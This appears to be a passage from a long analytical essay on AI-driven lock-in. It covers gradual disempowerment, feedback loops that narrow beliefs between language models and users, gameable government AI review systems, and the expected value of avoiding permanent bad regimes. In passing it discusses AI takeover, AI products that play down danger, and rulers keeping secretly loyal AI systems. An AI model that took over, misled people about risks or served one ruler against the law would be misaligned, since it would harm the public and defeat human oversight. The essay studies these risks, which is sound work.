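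Switching the systems off might also do too much harm once people no longer know how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss of skill and finds a critical level of AI capability beyond which a small improvement in AI can have sudden, large effects. In the model, people rebuild a skill from what they still know, so recovery is negligible once human skill is near zero. The paper calls this irreversible, but skill can still recover slowly if it hasn't reached zero. In the simplest equation of this kind, skill grows by up to 10% a year and more slowly as it approaches its maximum. Once the AI is gone, getting back to half the maximum takes 14 years from a starting level of 20%, 46 years from 1%, and 138 years from one in a million.

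The loss of skill is strictly permanent only if skill reaches zero and nobody can rediscover it. But a society that needed the lost skills to feed itself couldn't wait 46 years to recover them, so it would keep the AI running. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, much as American aviation regulators recommend that pilots do more manual flying.

### Could owners and voters take back control?

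Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give people the money. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree on a response, and slow change would give them time to do so. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though the alignment problem is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

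Defenders of the argument reply that property and benefits are only as secure as the state that enforces them. If people who live entirely on investments lose them, they have no wages to fall back on, unlike workers who lose their savings. Formal powers can also become empty, as in Britain, where taxes are still collected in the King's name though he has no real say over them. But British kings lost their powers partly through force. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed, so this example supports a struggle for power at least as well as a gradual slide.

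A leader might also ignore good advice and accept a century of wealth in return for letting AI control everything afterwards. Rivals who refused such a bargain might fall behind. Davidson outlines a version of the argument in which whole societies make this mistake. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs. People adopt beliefs that justify giving resources to AI systems that pursue nothing of value, and they prefer AI products that play down the danger. Cautious people still own part of the economy, but their share keeps shrinking.

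Whether reliance on AI becomes irreversible depends largely on whether those in charge can cooperate. Davidson thinks they would probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat of future punishment can sustain restraint. GideonF suggests that it could be a one-shot game, because each owner would like the others to restrain their AI so that he can outcompete them permanently. As in the earlier example of a permanent power grab, threats of later punishment fail if the victim can no longer carry them out. Owners would have time to retaliate against a rival that gained a few percentage points of market share a year, but they might not if it suddenly took a lasting lead.

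Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise against AI, and the conflict could begin well before the technology is ready. The path towards reliance on AI could then branch or reverse. Such opposition seems likely to matter, but it has to come early, while strikes still work.

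It is also unclear how much control people have to begin with. In a comment on GideonF's essay, David Manheim notes that even today a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company shut down a data centre. Without a measure of present control, it is hard to say how fast people are losing it or how much of the loss is due to AI.

The argument is more convincing as a case that most people could lose control than that everyone could. If a few owners and officials keep control, the outcome resembles the landowners' council, and it is nearly absorbing if they are very unlikely to want a change. It is strictly absorbing only if no human can redirect the AI systems and the systems never restore human control themselves, which is the least supported part of the argument.

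### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People could also stop wanting to change something because they have become too sure of a false belief. Qiu and colleagues study a loop in which language models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and new models learn from those people. Nobody has to be trying to shift opinion, unlike in Kunievsky's model, where elites do so deliberately.

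In one formal model, *N* − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it with random error. In every period, the language model combines everyone's beliefs, and each person combines the language model's last answer with their own measurements. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

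The language model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. When a measurement reaches the language model, it counts for λ₁ of its original weight. When it then returns to the *N* − 1 people, it counts for λ₁λ₂ of its original weight with each of them. One round trip therefore multiplies its total weight in the population by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, this product is exactly 1.

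| (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Total weight of a measurement after 50 round trips (a new one has weight 1) | Result in 15 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Beliefs approach the truth |
| 1.0 | 51 | Beliefs approach the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 1.1 | 1,281 | Every run settles on a false value |

When the product is 0.9, the echoes fade and no measurement ever counts for more than 10 measurements, so later evidence can correct early errors. At 1.1, the echoes grow, and measurements from the first ten round trips always keep about 61% of the total weight, no matter how many more measurements people make. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs reach the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is larger.

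The proof doesn't give the size of the lasting error. With 100 people, a product of 1.1 and equal trust in both directions, it is typically around 2% of the error in a single measurement, because the early errors mostly cancel. It could be far larger if early measurements shared a bias, as they might if everyone had relied on the same bad source. Larger populations don't necessarily cross the threshold more easily, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

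If trust stays fixed above the threshold, the false belief is absorbing. If trust can fall, the belief is hard to reverse but not permanent. Suppose the product is 1.1 for 50 round trips, until a scandal reduces it to 0.9. The weight built up before the scandal then shrinks by 10% per round trip, and after about 28 round trips the rest of the evidence outweighs it. But this requires people to trust the language model less, and they may see little reason to while it keeps confirming what they already believe. Fact-checking, or AI that learns from sources other than people, could also weaken the loop.

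Qiu and colleagues ran a second set of simulations with beliefs written in ordinary language. One hundred simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their own views. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both the people and the authority. The topics were four opinions from an online debating forum, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and views within each group became much more alike. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

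The same study analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They scored the diversity of the concepts users raised on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

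Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in these trends when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

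This is weak evidence for lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity drops and call for randomised experiments. The concepts people mention also aren't the same as their beliefs, and people could still disagree plenty about a narrower range of topics. Even if the loop caused the drops, the data wouldn't show that they were hard to reverse.

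### Review systems that the next government inherits

Governments can also create a lasting weakness while trying to keep AI under control. Peterson (2026) notes in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that language models can fail unpredictably, so officials can use them for legal decisions only if someone can check the results. Agencies therefore add a layer of rules, records and tests that passes some proposed actions and flags others. A later government that wants to misuse the agency can keep revising a plan until it passes. If each version has a 2% chance of both passing and surviving later challenges, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after five attempts and 64% after fifty. Human officials would make this harder because they might disagree with one another, talk to journalists or refuse to cooperate.

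The formal model has three main choices:

- **Scale** is how much of the government's work goes through the system.
- **Codification** is how far the system applies the same written standards to every case.
- **Safeguards** limit how many versions insiders can test, separate review from the officials who carry out decisions, and help courts or others reverse abuses quickly.

Governments tend to codify their rules more fully as AI systems handle more cases. If human reviewers can examine 5% of all government cases, a system that handles 10% of the cases can send them half of its workload. A system that handles every case can send them only 5%, so it needs precise rules for nearly all the rest.

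Codification makes openly illegal acts easier to detect, but it also makes it easier to learn which acts will pass review. Suppose an autocratic successor's chance of succeeding through open abuse is 0.6(1 − *s*)², where *s* is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. His chance of succeeding through actions that pass review is 1 − e^(−0.5*xs*), where *x* is scale. The numbers are invented, but the second formula has the form Peterson uses.

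| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Either kind succeeds, limited use (*x* = 0.2) | Either kind succeeds, full use (*x* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 31% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 39% |

With full use, codification reduces the danger up to a codification level of about 0.62 and increases it beyond that. The first rules stop the most blatant abuses and later ones have less left to stop, but every additional rule helps insiders learn what will pass. With limited use, the turning point is about 0.92. Stronger safeguards also raise it if they make repeated attempts less effective. The turning point may disappear if clearer rules remove enough of the legal grey areas that insiders would exploit.

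A temporary budget crisis can push a government past the turning point, because the government needs the savings immediately and safeguards take years to build. Later governments inherit the system along with the services that depend on it. Peterson shows that even a government that wants to repair the system may stop early, once further changes no longer seem worth making. Such a government would also want to keep the records that help outsiders detect abuse while making the system harder for insiders to learn, which is more difficult than switching it off.

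The system is therefore hard to reverse but not absorbing. A determined government could rebuild it, and a large scandal might give it enough reason to. The greater danger is that an autocratic successor uses the system to weaken courts and elections before anyone rebuilds it. If one change of government in ten brought such a successor to power, the 33% in the table would mean a 3.3% chance of democratic failure per change, or about one failure in 30 changes. With limited AI use and the same codification, the rate would be about one in 67. Peterson proposes ways to test the theory, such as checking whether agencies only partly undo their use of AI after a crisis, but offers no measurements yet.

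## What reducing the risk of lock-in is worth

Safeguards like the ones Peterson recommends cost money and slow governments down. Stronger measures, such as sharing the best AI with rivals, could be dangerous. To judge whether any of these measures is worth it, we need to estimate how much a society gains by avoiding lock-in. Depending on the assumptions, the gain could be a few decades of better government or hundreds of thousands of years.

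### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose an open society is worth v_O per year, by whatever standard we choose, and a bad locked-in one is worth v_B. Each year the open society has a small chance λ of falling into bad lock-in. Bad lock-in ends at rate μ, the exit rate, and the society is then open again. Under either arrangement, everything ends at rate r, for example through human extinction.

Now compare two copies of the same society, one still open and one that has just entered lock-in. The open copy gains v_O − v_B more each year. Its advantage ends when it falls into lock-in too, when the other copy escapes, or when both come to an end. Together these events arrive at a rate of r + λ + μ, so the advantage lasts 1/(r + λ + μ) years on average. Avoiding lock-in now is therefore worth

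(v_O − v_B)/(r + λ + μ).

The table gives this value in years' worth of the difference v_O − v_B, with r at one in a million.

| Yearly risk of lock-in (λ) | Lock-in never ends (μ = 0) | Lock-in ends at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 908 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999 |

The result depends almost entirely on the largest of the three rates. If bad regimes kept ending at the historical rate for autocracies, 4.8% a year, avoiding one would never be worth more than about 21 years of the difference. The million-year figure holds only if lock-in is permanent and a society that avoids it once is safe from it forever.

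The size of v_O − v_B depends on one's ethical standard. The landowners' council and the republic had the same total payoff, so someone who cares only about totals would value them equally. The formula also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. Someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year has to add that 1% to the denominator, and then no entry in the table can exceed 100.

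### Removing the risk once

Suppose λ is 1% a year, lock-in is permanent, and a reform removes the risk for ten years, after which it returns. The reform gives society ten more open years on average, so it is worth ten years of the difference, however long humanity might survive. Halving the risk permanently would raise the expected open period from 100 years to 200.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) makes the corresponding argument about human extinction. In its simplest model, taken from Ord, each century has value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, this time measured per century. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks, gains *fv*. Reducing the risk from 20% to 10% therefore gains half a century's value, as does reducing it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely gains one century's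 value.

Many people who consider extinction likely also consider preventing it overwhelmingly important. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because a society that survives a 20% risk this century probably won't survive many more. The two beliefs conflict more if later centuries are worth more than this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

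| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| In proportion to time squared | 4.5v | 49,950v |

If the risk of lock-in is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century would be worth only five ninths as much as one century.

The usual reply is that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a few dangerous centuries followed by safety. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.01% after that. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three, because society will probably be destroyed before it reaches safety. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would restore the case for reducing risk, but he considers the hypothesis poorly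 supported.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over a long future, and against ignoring the risks that remain. Both mistakes are easy to make with lock-in. If λ is 1% a year, the chance of staying open for a century is 36.8%, and reducing λ to 0.97% over the century would raise the chance by one percentage point. Raising the chance of staying open for a thousand years by one point would require reducing λ to 0.46% for all thousand years.

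### What an open future leads to

So far, an open society could only stay open or fall into bad lock-in. Suppose it can also enter, at a rate *g*, a good permanent state worth v_G a year. This could be the protected constitution from the first Markov chain, or any arrangement that keeps most choices open and makes bad lock-in impossible. The safe period after a time of perils would be one such state.

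If bad lock-in never ends, an open society reaches the good state before the bad one with a probability of about *g*/(λ + *g*). The good state is worth (v_G − v_B)/r more than the bad one. When r is small, avoiding lock-in now is therefore worth roughly

*g*/(λ + *g*) × (v_G − v_B)/r.

In the next table, λ is still 1%, r is still one in a million, and the good state is assumed to be worth as much per year as the open one.

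| Yearly chance of entering the good state (*g*) | Value of avoiding lock-in now, in years of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 |

Adding a one in 10,000 yearly chance of permanent safety multiplies the value by a hundred. Temporary measures also become far more valuable. With *g* at 1%, removing the risk of lock-in for ten years raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to about 54.8%. That is worth about 48,000 years of the difference, compared with ten years when there is no good state.

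These large values depend on the good state being almost permanent. If it failed at 0.1% a year and left society open again, the 500,000 years in the last row would shrink to about 1,100. Someone who thinks technology will make tyranny permanent but free institutions will stay fragile should therefore expect little benefit from avoiding lock-in once.

Another possibility is to make bad lock-in easier to leave. Suppose there is no good permanent state and λ is 1%, but every bad arrangement has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. Society is then open about 9% of the time in the long run, or about 91,000 years in a million. Without any exit, it would be open for only 100 years on average. A reliable exit, even a slow one, is therefore worth far more here than preventing any single lock-in. But rulers have strong reasons to close the exit. If they also have a 0.1% chance each year of closing it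 permanently, society can expect only about 200 open years before it is stuck.

### Whether the effects would wash out

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the far future. The main objection, which they call the *washing-out hypothesis*, is that an action's expected effects fade so quickly that the near future matters most. Their answer relies on *persistent states*, which correspond to the absorbing and nearly absorbing states described earlier. If the world might soon settle into one of several persistent states that differ in value, and someone can change the chances of each, the effects of doing so won't fade quickly.

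Greaves and MacAskill's examples include extinction and an authoritarian leader who hands power to a superintelligent AI that shares his goals. For AI catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would lower the probability by 0.001 percentage points. Their most cautious estimate of the future population is 10 billion people per century for a million years, which would mean that each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. Spending $100 on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figures for AI.

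The comparison also depends on what happens after the catastrophe is avoided. If an equally bad catastrophe still had a 1% chance of happening each year, the gain would last about 100 years instead of a million. The same $100 would then save the equivalent of 0.01 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. With the larger estimates of future population, which include settling space, the benefit could shrink much more and still exceed that of bednets. But most of those extra people would live far in the future, so a persistent risk would also remove a larger share of the benefit.

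Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models this problem. Later events can cancel what an action achieved, either by destroying the good state it protected or by producing that state anyway. For an action that prevents lock-in, these events would be a later fall into lock-in, or an escape from the lock-in that would have happened without the action. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health work, which yields about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. In a version of the model where people settle space at a constant speed, the research does more good if cancelling events occur at a rate below about 0.0135% a year, or one every 7,400 years.

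This threshold depends on many guesses about population, space travel and how much the research would achieve. Duration also matters more here than in the simple formula. When value grows with the cube of time, halving the rate of cancelling events multiplies the total by 16 instead of 2. Tarsney notes that the model could also apply to lasting improvements in political institutions, though he uses extinction because it is easier to quantify.

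Nobody knows the true rate, and when we average over the possible rates, the low ones count most. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that λ is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is zero, with no good permanent state and no exit from the bad one. The expected value of avoiding lock-in is then about 10,100 years of the difference, and 99% of it comes from the case where λ is zero. Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which many people are reluctant to act on.

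*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that replies to Thorstad, argues that the relevant probabilities need not be tiny. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will, or won't, survive for a billion years. It also points out that even a constant extinction risk might be far below the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern used. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same duration, so the lower estimate affects the result more.

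That is a good reason not to treat high extinction risk as settled, but it is less helpful for lock-in. There is some evidence that natural extinction risks are low, but we can't establish from history that any society has a near-zero chance of losing its freedom. The main reason to expect such a low chance is that AI might protect good institutions as well as bad ones. Anyone who gives this argument some weight should also accept that bad institutions could become permanent.

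### Could early events decide the outcome?

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that constant change in the past doesn't rule out lock-in, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He expects powerful AI to add another source of stability by letting people choose the values of the beings that succeed them. A dictator who could choose his subjects' preferences wouldn't need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel.

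Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill thinks that a government could make itself permanent in stages, which he calls reaching *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose that the stages last 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on, and that the government has a 10% chance of failing in each. It would fail eventually, but it has a 48% chance of completing seven stages, which take 1,270 years. If the chance of failure halves at every stage, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever. (An open society that kept improving its defences could benefit in the same way.)

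Early events can also matter without locking anything in. If the United States or China became dominant, its government might change many times afterwards, but the long-run outcome could still depend on which country had become dominant. The formula with only open and locked-in states leaves this out because it treats every open society as having the same prospects.

MacAskill also challenges the idea that only extinction has permanent effects. If humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth, and that if none did, there would be a roughly even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. That leaves about a 25% chance that this part of space would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if space were certain to stay empty without us. Similarly,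 an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. People who want to prevent this for the sake of the far future must believe that one lasting civilisation can be predictably better than another, so they cannot easily dismiss lasting differences between human governments.

He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a judgement, and even if it is right, about two thirds will remain. The consistency argument is stronger than the estimate because it doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. But it shows only that lasting political differences are possible in principle, and people might still be bad at predicting which would be better.

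### The value of waiting

People who expect to learn more have an extra reason to avoid irreversible choices. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should subtract from the benefits of development the *option value* of waiting, which is the value of being able to act on later information.

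Suppose a country can permanently hand part of its government to AI. Doing so is equally likely to raise the country's payoff by 10 in every period or lower it by 5, and the country will learn which after one period. With a discount factor of 0.9, committing now is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25. Waiting one period, then committing only if the change would raise its payoff, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. A reversible trial is best, at 47.5, because the country also gets the first period's expected gain of 2.5.

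Waiting helps only if the country learns something and still has a choice afterwards. If it learns nothing, waiting reduces the value of committing from 25 to 22.5. If it would learn something but a rival might first remove the choice and leave it with its old payoff, waiting is better than committing as long as the chance of this is below 44%. If the rival would instead impose the bad outcome permanently, the chance must be below 22%. Supporters and opponents of delay may therefore agree about the value of information but disagree about what rivals will do.

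Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to stop using it. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually while learning about the danger. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the harm will adopt too fast.

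Greaves and MacAskill point to two other ways of keeping options open: funding research and saving money to spend when better opportunities appear. They argue that even if nobody can usefully influence the far future today, it would be surprising if nobody ever could. But a fund set up to wait for such an opportunity has to survive until then. A future government might misuse the money, so the founders would need to entrench the fund's purpose.

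### When permanence is worth having

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that permanently preventing bad lock-in may itself require some stability. This fits the calculation above, in which almost all the value came from a good state or an exit that lasted. But almost everyone considers their own values worth protecting. MacAskill notes that a liberal who fears a future fascist regime could think it reckless not to entrench liberal values, and that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy.

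Even well-meaning people could entrench too much. Some moral progress may have happened because new generations didn't fully share their parents' views. MacAskill worries that this source of progress might disappear if people could design their successors to accept the moral norms of the day. The permanent state would then be worth less than what a society that could still learn could have achieved.

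Barriers to change have a similar drawback. Suppose a constitution makes all major changes harder, which lowers λ from 1% to 0.2% but also lowers *g* from 1% to 0.05%. The chance of reaching the good state first falls from 50% to 20%, even though bad lock-in is five times less likely each year. A barrier improves the odds of reaching the good state first only if it reduces the yearly chance of bad lock-in by a larger proportion than that of good reform. This strengthens the earlier case for entrenching elections and free speech but not particular policies.

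Protection against other dangers can create the same problem. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through uniformity and authoritarian control. This would lower the future's expected value from 99% of its original level to 95%. They use the example to argue against *maxipok*, Bostrom's rule that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

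Their conclusion assumes that the danger passes after a century. If the 1% risk returned every century, and all other risks came to 0.01% per century, civilisation would last about 99 centuries without the world government and 10,000 with it. A 5% loss would then be small compared with the gain. The world government is the worse choice only if people can find another defence within about five centuries. Since they might, a temporary government would be more attractive than a permanent one, if it really would step down.

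### Which measures change which rates

Proposals to reduce the risk of lock-in work on different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share access to the best AI | Lower λ, by making a seizure of power less likely to succeed | Models of power grabs and the history of rival states |
| Build AI that won't help one person break the law | Lower λ, and keep μ above zero | The role of disobedient soldiers in past coups and revolts |
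| Put expiry dates on treaties and delegated powers | Raise μ | Models of bargaining and the use of such dates in ordinary law |
| Give independent bodies the power to remove rulers | Lower λ and raise μ | Models and data on dictatorships |
| Hand tasks to AI more slowly | Lower λ while people learn | Models of irreversible choice |

None of this evidence comes from a government whose soldiers and officials are mostly AI, because no such government exists. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an overview of actions that might improve the long-run future, warns that its proposals are only potential actions and haven't been deeply vetted.

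Sharing access has the clearest theoretical support, but it could also increase the risk of extinction. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the supply chain for AI chips across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. If this halves λ while *g* stays at 1%, the chance of a good ending rises from one half to two thirds. But the total value would still fall if having more groups with powerful AI permanently raised the yearly chance of extinction by more than a third. Sharing access among several groups that can check one another is therefore easier to defend than giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities.

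Limits on personal loyalty are meant to make AI systems refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers have sometimes done. These limits lower λ only if outsiders can verify them, since a leader could otherwise keep secretly loyal systems in reserve. A system that obeys the law also offers little protection once a ruler controls the legislature. To raise μ, the system would have to accept a lawful change of government even if the ruler opposed it.

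Expiry dates are easier to test, because legislatures already use them. If a power must be renewed every 20 years and each vote has a 10% chance of ending it, its exit rate is about 0.5% a year. If the ruler controls the vote, the rate may be zero. An expiry date on a good safeguard gives its opponents regular chances to remove it, so expiry dates suit experimental powers better than they suit the courts that supervise those powers. MacAskill and Assadi would require renewal of major treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings. They also suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, because distant star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever took them first would keep them.

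The evidence for removal powers is the most extensive, but much of it concerns replacing rulers within the same system. When Roman emperors were killed, new emperors took their place, and the captains in Myerson's model protected only their own pay. A removal power is more likely to prevent lock-in if the people who hold it answer to the wider population and have some force that the ruler's AI can't override. Meeting those conditions is much harder than writing the power into a constitution.

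Slower delegation gives people time to find mistakes and helps them keep their skills, but it may also delay good reforms. In the earlier Markov chain, delay alone hardly changed where society ended up, so the benefit has to come from what people learn or build in the meantime. A country that slows down alone could also fall behind rivals that delegate faster, as the cautious firms did in the earlier example, so slower delegation probably needs agreement among the leading countries and companies.

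Such agreements may be possible only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the parties need to agree to share power before AI starts to speed up its own development. The two factions that shared an army could likewise have agreed more easily before they knew which was stronger.
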